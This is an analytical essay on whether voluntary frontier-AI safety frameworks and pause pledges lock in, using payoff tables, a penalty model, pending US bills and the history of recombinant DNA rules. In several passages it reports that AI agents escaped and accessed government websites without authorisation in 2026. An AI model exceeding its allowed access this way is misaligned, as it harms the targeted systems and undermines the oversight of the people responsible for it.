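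Automation could weaken learning effects further. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. If a company relied on such systems, little of its staff's expertise would become obsolete when a rule changed. The company might still depend on software designed around one regulator's requirements, and replacing that software would be a setup cost.

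Better data could settle much of this, but developers don't seem to publish it.

| What to measure | If past investment binds the company | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per report | Fall with practice and jump when the rule changes | Fall with practice and stay low |
| One-off spending | The company has to repeat most of it under a new rule | The company reuses most of what it bought |
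| Reuse of tests | Staff lose most of their tests when the rule changes | The same tests serve both rules |
| Staff turnover | Specialists in the old rule leave or need long retraining | The same people quickly take on the new work |

Researchers could collect some of these figures when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will by then have had a year's practice with SB 53, while a company that first becomes large enough to be covered during 2027 will have had none. If both kinds of company recorded the hours they spent on their first New York framework, the difference would show how much skill had carried over from California. Most of it should carry over, because the two laws are so similar. A new California law under which the state set the safety standard would be a harder test, because companies would have to show that they met the state's standard after years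 of writing their own.

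## Coordination effects: whether each party gains when others keep the same rules

Setup costs and learning effects work inside a single company, while coordination effects depend on what other companies do. Coordination effects can keep developers following a rule only if each developer does best by doing what the others do. With some rules, a developer instead gains most by breaking the rule while its rivals keep it.

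### A reporting format and a pause pledge

Suppose companies A and B write their risk reports in an old format, which is worth 2 to each. A new format would be worth 4. Each company also gains 4 if both use the same format, because auditors and customers can then compare the reports. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and all the figures are invented.

| | B uses the old format | B uses the new format |
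|---|---|---|
| **A uses the old format** | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
| **A uses the new format** | 4, 2 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps the old format, A gets 6 by keeping it too and only 4 by moving. If B moves, A gets 8 by moving too and only 2 by staying. So A should match B, and two companies that start with the old format will keep it, although each would gain 2 if they moved together. The effect grows with the number of companies using the format. If ten other companies used the old format and each match were worth 4, a company that moved by itself would lose 40 and gain 2.

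A pause pledge has different payoffs. Here each company can pause until its safeguards are ready, or race ahead.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 2 | 3, 3 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B. They therefore both race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gains 1 by racing if B races too, but 3 if B pauses, so the pledge is most tempting to break when the other party keeps it. The reporting format can therefore become locked in on its own, while the pause pledge needs some outside force to sustain it.

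Even for formats, the gains from matching look small so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have always used different scales for dangerous abilities. Anthropic later abolished its escalating levels and OpenAI dropped its low and medium ratings, and neither seems to have lost anything by differing from the other. The gains could grow if regulators begin to compare reports closely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols, which would make matching more valuable.

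### Should one developer pause alone?

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in version 3.0 of its policy mainly because it thought a developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones take the lead. That argument assumes payoffs like those in the second table. An earlier text, quoted in a reader's comment on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had already warned that such commitments might be "too hard to enforce across the board" and end up binding only responsible actors.

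Critics reply that a pause could change what the others do. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem.

The table shows that this disagreement depends on how likely B is to follow if A pauses, and on A's payoff if B doesn't. If B is racing, A gets 3 by racing too. By pausing, A gets 2 if B carries on and 6 if B follows. Pausing therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that B follows is above 25%. But Anthropic believes that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. If that lowered the payoff from pausing alone from 2 to −4, the chance would have to be above 70%. B would also have to keep its pause afterwards, when it could get 9 by racing, so the critics' argument is strongest if a pause leads to a law.

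Williams and Freund add that a company which blames a collective action problem for its retreat should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader control of the pace of AI. A law changes the payoffs directly. If it imposed a penalty of 4 for racing, A would get 5 by racing against a company that paused and −1 by racing against one that raced, so pausing would be better in both cases.

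Accidents can have the same effect as a penalty. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, despite commercial pressure to continue. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that investors were disappointed by OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and asked whether a company in that position would delay its models. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the following month, after its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It then delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

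These pauses count against the simple version of Anthropic's argument, because a developer with a strong rival stopped without any promise that the rival would stop too. But they don't show a coordination effect, because a company that fears its own model will break into someone else's systems has a reason to pause whatever its competitors do. That reason is weaker for dangers that would mostly harm other people or appear only after a release.

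There is some evidence that restraint by one company encourages restraint by others. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in mid-September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. OpenAI's second pause began about a week later, and Anthropic halted its own general releases at the end of November. But all the companies were reacting to the same series of escapes, so they might have slowed down without each other's example. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for the slowdown. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve that lead.

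### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can try to avoid the losing outcome by making its promises conditional on what others do. Version 3.0 contains what Anthropic calls "competitor-contingent commitments", including the promises to delay that apply only when it has strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and can match them at a similar cost.

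The matching clause has the opposite effect to the escape clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote earlier. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 2, 5 and 8. An escape clause that lets each relax its safeguards because a rival is less careful can bring all three down to 2, while a clause that requires each to match the best should bring all three up to 8. A matching clause also reduces the disadvantage of going first, because a company that adopts a burdensome safeguard can expect its rivals to take on a similar burden soon.

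Williams and Freund welcome the clause for this reason and want other companies to copy it. But its conditions leave Anthropic a lot of leeway. Developers disclose very little about how they protect their model weights, so Anthropic may never get strong evidence that a rival does it better. A safeguard that delays each release by a week costs a company more if it has more customers waiting. The clause also can't raise standards above those of the most careful rival, and those may still be too low.

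The outcome of other conditional promises depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic's old policy was strict unless competitors were lax, while version 3.0, as Williams and Freund observe, starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Two companies that can't see each other's safeguards would both stay strict under the old rule. Under the new one, each would wait for evidence about the other, and both would stay loose. Either outcome can sustain itself once in place, though version 3.0 made the looser one more likely. Conditional promises can therefore create a kind of lock-in that an unconditional pause pledge can't.

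The number of rivals matters too, because one of Anthropic's promises to delay applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for its safety. A single careless company can therefore release all the others from their promises. If each competitor had an independent 80% chance of meeting the condition, two competitors would both meet it 64% of the time, but five would all meet it only 33% of the time.

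### A model of promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study when developers keep such promises. Two developers race towards a large prize over many rounds. In each round they can follow safety precautions, which take money and time, or skip them and move faster. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

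In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and takes a safe developer about 100 rounds to reach. The two developers also share a market worth 4 per round, and precautions cost 1 per round. Skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is 60%, a developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
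| **Unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Two safe developers each get 51 per round (50 from sharing the prize, plus 2 from the market, less 1 for precautions). Either could raise its payoff to 61 by cutting corners, but if both do, each gets only 31.

With these numbers, two developers are jointly better off taking precautions if the chance of disaster is above about 33%, but unsafe behaviour tends to spread unless that chance is above about 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is the better outcome for both in the model, so punishing all of it would suppress useful innovation. Han and colleagues therefore looked for a more selective approach.

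The proposed solution is a voluntary agreement. Before a race, each developer can offer to follow the precautions, and the promise binds them only if both agree. A developer that refuses can cut corners without punishment, but if one signs and then cheats, either the other signatory or an outside institution penalizes it by slowing it down.

Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy successful developers and occasionally try a random strategy. At low risk, most developers refuse to sign and openly skip precautions. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers sign, keep their word and punish cheats, but skip precautions if the other side won't sign. At high risk, most take precautions without signing anything. So the promises help most at intermediate risk, where incentives would otherwise lead to a bad outcome.

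The penalty has to slow the cheat more than the punisher. A safe developer moves at a speed of 1 and an unsafe one at 1.5. If the punisher gives up 0.3 to slow the cheat by 1, the punisher continues at 0.7 and the cheat drops to 0.5. If the punisher has to give up 1, it stops while the cheat is still moving, and developers that sign and cheat begin to appear in the population. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

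The companies' real pledges lacked such penalties, so nobody could fine a signatory of the Seoul commitments for loosening its pause pledge. In the model, nobody can rewrite a promise during the race, but a developer covered by SB 53 can avoid a penalty by publishing a weaker framework.

Other assumptions limit how well the model applies to real firms. Its numbers are illustrative, and it has a hundred developers that imitate each other, whereas frontier AI has a handful that plan deliberately. The model also assumes that signatories can see when someone cheats, which is doubtful for safeguards that operate inside a company.

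The most serious omission is harm to everyone else. In the model, a disaster destroys only the developer's own gains. If the chance of disaster is 20%, two unsafe developers get about 62 each, compared with 51 if both are safe, so the unsafe race counts as the better outcome. But if each disaster also did more than 53 in harm to the public, precautions would be better overall. A catastrophe that killed many people would do far more harm than that. The model supports the general point that a pledge needs a penalty if keeping it lowers a developer's gains, but it is a poor guide to which risks are low enough to ignore.

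### Auditors, customers and other third parties

Third parties could supply the missing penalties, or make following the same rules more valuable to companies. There is little evidence that they have done either.

Amodei believes strongly that recruits can put pressure on companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as getting companies to compete on safety.

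Competition of this kind can spread a practice, but it differs from a coordination effect. A company gains the most recruits from a safeguard when its rivals lack it, and the advantage disappears when everyone has it. The practice becomes hard to abandon only if recruits come to expect it everywhere and avoid any company that drops it. Recruits don't seem to have avoided Anthropic after it retreated from its pause pledge.

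Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two further problems. Candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which misleads other companies about how much the practice matters. And the strategy works best for the leading company, as Amodei concedes, so it encourages companies to race for more capable models as well as better practices.

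Auditors have a clearer interest in common rules, since an auditor with several clients would save work if they all reported the same way. But few laws require developers to hire an auditor, so auditors have little power yet to insist on a format. Insurers could go further by charging more to any company that left a common standard, though how much more would depend on the damages they expected to pay. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep companies liable for the harm they cause, but both think liability isn't enough by itself. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. A firm worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could cover at most a tenth of it.

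Industry bodies and standards organisations can agree on a common text more easily than punish anyone for ignoring it. All members of the Frontier Model Forum have safety frameworks, but the four companies that loosened their pause pledges are among them. Membership may give a company a reason to keep its framework, but it evidently doesn't stop the company from weakening the most demanding promises in it.

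Governments are the third parties best able to impose a penalty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). While the accord remains voluntary, it may make the companies' procedures more alike, but a company that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment.

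### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI has proposed a more direct way to change the payoffs. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from being left behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

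In the pause table, such an agreement would remove the payoff of 9 for racing while the other company holds back. But someone would have to detect breaches, and the penalty would have to be large enough to deter them. Racing against a company that pauses brings an extra 3, so if inspectors caught half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 6. Without inspections, no penalty would be enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it hasn't specified a test for this.

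The proposal is more specific about measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that developers use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, which is a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

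A shared limit needs a score that means the same thing at every company, and this score doesn't yet. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company tests on its own code, so their scales can't be compared. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that the score depends on how a model divides text into fragments. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one divides the passage into 240 fragments and the other into 300, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8. That difference is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from 0.99 to 0.76. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

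Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if they capped only pretraining, and Anthropic warns that reinforcement learning may be more dangerous. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. A limit on loss would treat them the same, much as a compute threshold can miss improvements made after pretraining. But OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), so the objection applies mainly to relying on perplexity alone.

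Choosing a shared measure has payoffs like those of choosing a reporting format. OpenAI and Anthropic may each prefer their own measure, but both would gain from one that let them verify each other's progress. Once regulators and evaluators had organised their work around it, a company that switched alone would lose that benefit. Any limit set using the measure would still be like the pause pledge, because a company would gain most by crossing it while the others held back. The shared measure could therefore last for years even if companies repeatedly moved or broke the limits.

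## Adaptive expectations: whether the belief that rules will last makes them last

Coordination effects arise when a company benefits from its rivals keeping the same rule. With adaptive expectations, a company prepares for the rule it expects to prevail, and its preparations make that rule more likely to prevail.

Coordination effects and adaptive expectations can be distinguished by changing only what companies expect. Suppose a government credibly ruled out any AI law for ten years. Two companies that shared a report format would still gain from being able to compare their reports, but a company that had adopted the format only because it expected a law to require it would no longer have that reason to use it.

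### How a forecast could help to pass a law

An AI company that expects a voluntary pledge to become law would comply early, because building safeguards without a deadline is cheaper than building them in a hurry. It would then support a law that matches what it already does, since the law would add little to its own costs and make its rivals spend the same on safeguards, and its support would make the law more likely.

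Suppose five developers can each comply now for $4 million or wait and pay $10 million if the law passes. If nobody complies early, the law has a 20% chance of passing. Each developer that complies early raises that chance by 12 percentage points, because it stops opposing the law and shows legislators that the rule is workable.

| Other developers that comply early | Chance of the law if this one waits | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of complying now | Better choice |
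|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $2.0 million | $4 million | Wait |
| 1 | 32% | $3.2 million | $4 million | Wait |
| 2 | 44% | $4.4 million | $4 million | Comply |
| 4 | 68% | $6.8 million | $4 million | Comply |

A developer should comply if it expects at least two of the others to. If all five expect the others to comply, they all do, so the belief comes true and the chance rises to 80%. The belief that the others will wait also comes true, because all five then wait, and the chance stays at 20%.

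Now suppose a serious accident adds 50 percentage points to the chance of a law. Waiting then costs at least $7 million on average, so every developer complies whatever it believes about the others. Their forecast is correct, but it no longer affects what they do. Crediting this mechanism therefore requires showing that people expected a rule before it existed and that their expectation helped produce it.

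Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 about three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, partly because the bill would formalise what the company and other large developers already did. This fits the last step of adaptive expectations, in which companies support rules they have already adapted to. It is harder to show the earlier step, that Anthropic and its rivals wrote their safety frameworks because they expected such a law. They also wanted goodwill, and many had promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

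### Hopes in 2023 and retreat in early 2025

The White House commitments of July 2023 were a stopgap until legislation, so the companies at least allowed for new laws. That November, Dario Amodei told governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that policies like Anthropic's were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it. Anthropic's original theory of influence was that companies would refine the idea and governments would turn the best parts into rules. Amodei expressed this as a hope and did not say how likely it was.

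Much of it came true. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and these frameworks are a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. None of those laws includes the pause pledge.

Later accounts make the plan sound more definite. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026) went through Anthropic's review of what the policy was supposed to achieve. Anthropic counted its stronger safeguards, its rivals' frameworks and the new state laws as successes. It had also hoped for agreement about how dangerous particular models were, but this never came, and government action had been slow. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

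Bowman's remark is good evidence that some people at Anthropic had expected more from governments. We can't tell from it how likely they thought regulation was in 2023, because people tend to remember their earlier views differently once they know the outcome. A prediction market is more useful here because each price has a date. Mowshowitz mentions one on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, which a critic opened after an Anthropic researcher had predicted a substantial chance of this. By April 2026 the market price implied a chance of about 0%.

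The record for early 2025 is clearer about what the US government wanted than about what companies expected. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January, and in February Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Another January order led to the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*. Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that would renew by default. His bill, which didn't appear to be aimed at frontier developers, would also have required a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, according to Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*.

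If companies had been writing frameworks mainly because they expected a federal law, they should have lost interest after the revocation. Meta published its first framework within weeks of it. Meta may have been keeping the promise it made at Seoul, or it may still have expected rules from Europe or the states. OpenAI added its escape clause in April, which is consistent with a weaker expectation of regulation, but it gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason.

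Europe is a better comparison because everyone could foresee that the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would begin in August 2025. That July, OpenAI said it would sign the Code of Practice and Meta said it would not, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Expecting the same rules therefore didn't lead the two companies to act alike, although Meta could still comply in another way.

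### From pessimism to alarm in 2026

When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely" (quoted in Williams and Freund). This forecast mattered to the decision because Anthropic no longer wanted to bear a burden alone when no law would impose it on competitors.

If adaptive expectations were strong, his pessimism should have helped bring about the outcome he expected. Legislators prefer to require what some company already does, and the best-known pause pledge was gone. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

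Expectations were still low in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The newsletter Transformer described it as the most serious AI safety bill so far, but its headline was *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Then, over the summer, AI agents escaped and carried out attacks. In August the Center for AI Safety reported that two members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The White House had also finished a framework under which companies could submit models for up to 30 days of government review before release. Officials called it voluntary and briefed the big companies, but did not plan to publish the details. Such secrecy weakens the mechanism, because companies that weren't briefed can't prepare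 for rules they haven't read.

Even in September, observers disagreed about what would follow. On the 15th, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. The same day, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described a Republican and a Democratic senator pressing for a vote on their joint bill. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". OpenAI backed a plan for mandatory independent audits that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

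*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Less than two years earlier, Trump had revoked a rule that required only reporting.

Karnofsky's forecast was not self-fulfilling. Within ten months, members of Congress were proposing powers to block a model's release, which go further than the pledge Anthropic had given up. The accidents seem to have mattered far more than anyone's earlier beliefs. Karnofsky may still turn out to be right, since Congress has passed none of the new bills.

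### The three bills before Congress

The main proposals in early December 2026 are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
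| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Outside checks, with no binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Existing template | Builds on it | Largely replaces it | Keeps the documents, replaces the company's authority |

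The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the July 2026 version defines a frontier model by the familiar 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish and follow a framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it had done so. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

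Those additions are substantial. SB 53 caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day, so a breach lasting a month could cost about $30 million. But a company that already complies with SB 53 could build on its existing framework.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A company's framework might survive as part of its application, but the company would no longer make the final decision about its own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing. If so, the bill builds on a different precedent from the state laws.

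The SAFE AI Act, outlined in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would require safety frameworks and incident reports, which are older kinds of documents, and give the government new powers. The government would set mandatory standards for models and could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated research. They consider the Act the strongest of the three bills and the only bipartisan one, with a single Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

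California may act sooner. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says the state has the first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest", and that this "begins to change in January". His plans largely follow the November report, so developers have a date and a rough target to plan for. However, he can't pass a law alone.

Auditors may respond to such promises before developers do. Williams and Freund point out that a commitment by Anthropic to work with outside reviewers would be a credible signal of demand and could help such organisations form. A promised law sends the same signal to the whole market. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, has already urged Newsom to call a special session. This resembles the last step of the chain, but an organisation founded to promote audits would presumably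 support them whatever it expected.

### Can a belief that keeps changing hold a rule in place?

Expectations of federal regulation rose with Biden's executive order in October 2023, fell when Trump revoked it fifteen months later, and rose again after the incidents of summer 2026. Expectations that reverse every year or two can do little to make rules last.

Suppose a compliance system costs $4 million and saves a company $2 million for each year the company still expects the law. If that expectation has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it lasts ten years on average, and the system saves an average of $20 million. If the chance is 50%, it lasts two years on average, and the average savings just equal the cost. A company that has watched Washington since 2023 would do better to wait, or to buy only what it would want under any rule.

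Federal plans for overriding state law have been just as unstable. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. A developer that had planned in July for a single national rule would now also have to plan for a stricter one from California.

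Even a short-lived expectation can have a lasting effect if a company builds a safeguard because it expects a law, then keeps the safeguard after the expectation fades. But the safeguard would then last because of setup costs, and the expectation would explain only why the company built it.

### Was the form easier to predict?

Defenders of the mechanism can answer that companies only needed to believe the law would require some published framework. That belief may have been much steadier than their predictions of how strict the law would be.

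Proposals since September 2025 support the expectation that the rules will last. Three states have made frameworks compulsory. A Republican plan from the Office of Senator Blackburn in December 2025 would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk, but it also required developers to write protocols for managing that risk and to publish transparency reports. The June draft aimed to "elevate" leading state laws to national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts also kept the framework. The people behind these proposals disagreed about much else, including whether states should have any say, but they proposed much the same document.

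That steadiness is recent. In the first half of 2025, Congress was still considering the moratorium on state laws, with no federal framework requirement to replace them. The belief in some compulsory framework has therefore had consistent support for only about fifteen months, though that is longer than any belief about strictness has lasted.

It may also have had little effect on anyone's behaviour. A framework takes little work to write, and after January 2026 large developers in California needed one by law. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it knew without any forecast that it had to keep publishing a framework.

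If adaptive expectations have stabilised anything, it is probably the requirement to publish a framework, which is the part of the rules that constrains companies least. A company could have forecast that requirement correctly in 2023 and still have been wrong about who would decide what the framework must achieve. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, in a letter that ARI (2026) published. Becerra and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want much the same.

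### Evidence from before the laws pass

To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what companies expected before each law passed and what they did because of those expectations. Public forecasts provide only part of this evidence. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (7 December 2026), Smith predicted that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but wouldn't end the patchwork of state rules. Researchers can check that prediction later, but it doesn't show whether a developer changed its plans.

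Investor disclosures come closer to showing what companies expect. Listed companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have to describe the main risks to their business, including regulation, in their annual reports, but the wording is often too general to help. A dated budget for complying with a bill that hadn't yet passed would be much better evidence, particularly if the company cut the budget when the bill failed.

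Lobbying positions are revealing but harder to interpret. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would forestall stronger rules later. A company might circulate such a bill because the bill matches its existing practice, as the chain predicts, or because the company expects stricter rules and wants to prevent them. Comparing the draft clause by clause with Anthropic's policy from the same month would help separate the two motives.

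The best evidence would come from moments when expectations about future rules changed suddenly and the technology did not. Examples include Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024, the Senate's vote against the moratorium in 2025, and the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters chose guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. If developers start preparing for government-set standards this winter, before any bill passes, and then lobby for the version they have prepared for, that will be the first good case of adaptive expectations in frontier AI. If they wait until a bill is signed, the change in expectations will have made little difference.

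## What fifty years of rules for genetic engineering show

Pierson's theory describes a process that can take decades, but the oldest arrangements for governing frontier AI are only about three years old. Genetic engineering has had rules since the mid-1970s, when the people developing the technology wrote the first ones before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

### A pause that everyone observed

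In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer.

In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that one kind gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species lacked. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that many colleagues objected but everyone complied.

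The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most agreed to resume the research under strict guidelines. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives their two principles, which were to build containment into the design of each experiment and to match the containment as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

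The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines combined two scales of containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on the way out. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use weakened bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. If 10 billion escaped, about 100 would survive, so physical barriers remained important.

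### What the NIH loosened and what it kept

The guidelines included a procedure for amending them, and the NIH began to relax them in 1978 as experience made the risks seem smaller. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Many scientists who worked with K-12 then had to notify only a local committee. Berg and Singer report that by 1995, after millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, most of this research was unregulated.

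The local biosafety committees have lasted. Since 1976 the NIH has required the institutions it funds to have one, and each committee must now include at least two members from outside the institution. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still tells researchers to take training on the guidelines every year and to get approval before they change an experiment.

Setup costs help explain how these committees grew. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that most of them also oversee other dangerous work, such as research on deadly pathogens, although the NIH doesn't require this. Institutions evidently preferred giving an existing committee more work to creating a second one. The committees also asked for guidance on experiments with plants and large animals, which led to an amendment recorded in the Federal Register (1994).

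Funding is a simpler explanation for why the committees survived at all. According to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an institution that receives any federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects that others pay for. Suppose a university has $100 million in federal grants and could save $50,000 a year by abolishing its committee. It would do better to keep the committee if abolishing it created more than a 0.05% chance each year of losing the grants. That incentive would have been just as strong in the committee's first year, so it isn't evidence of increasing returns.

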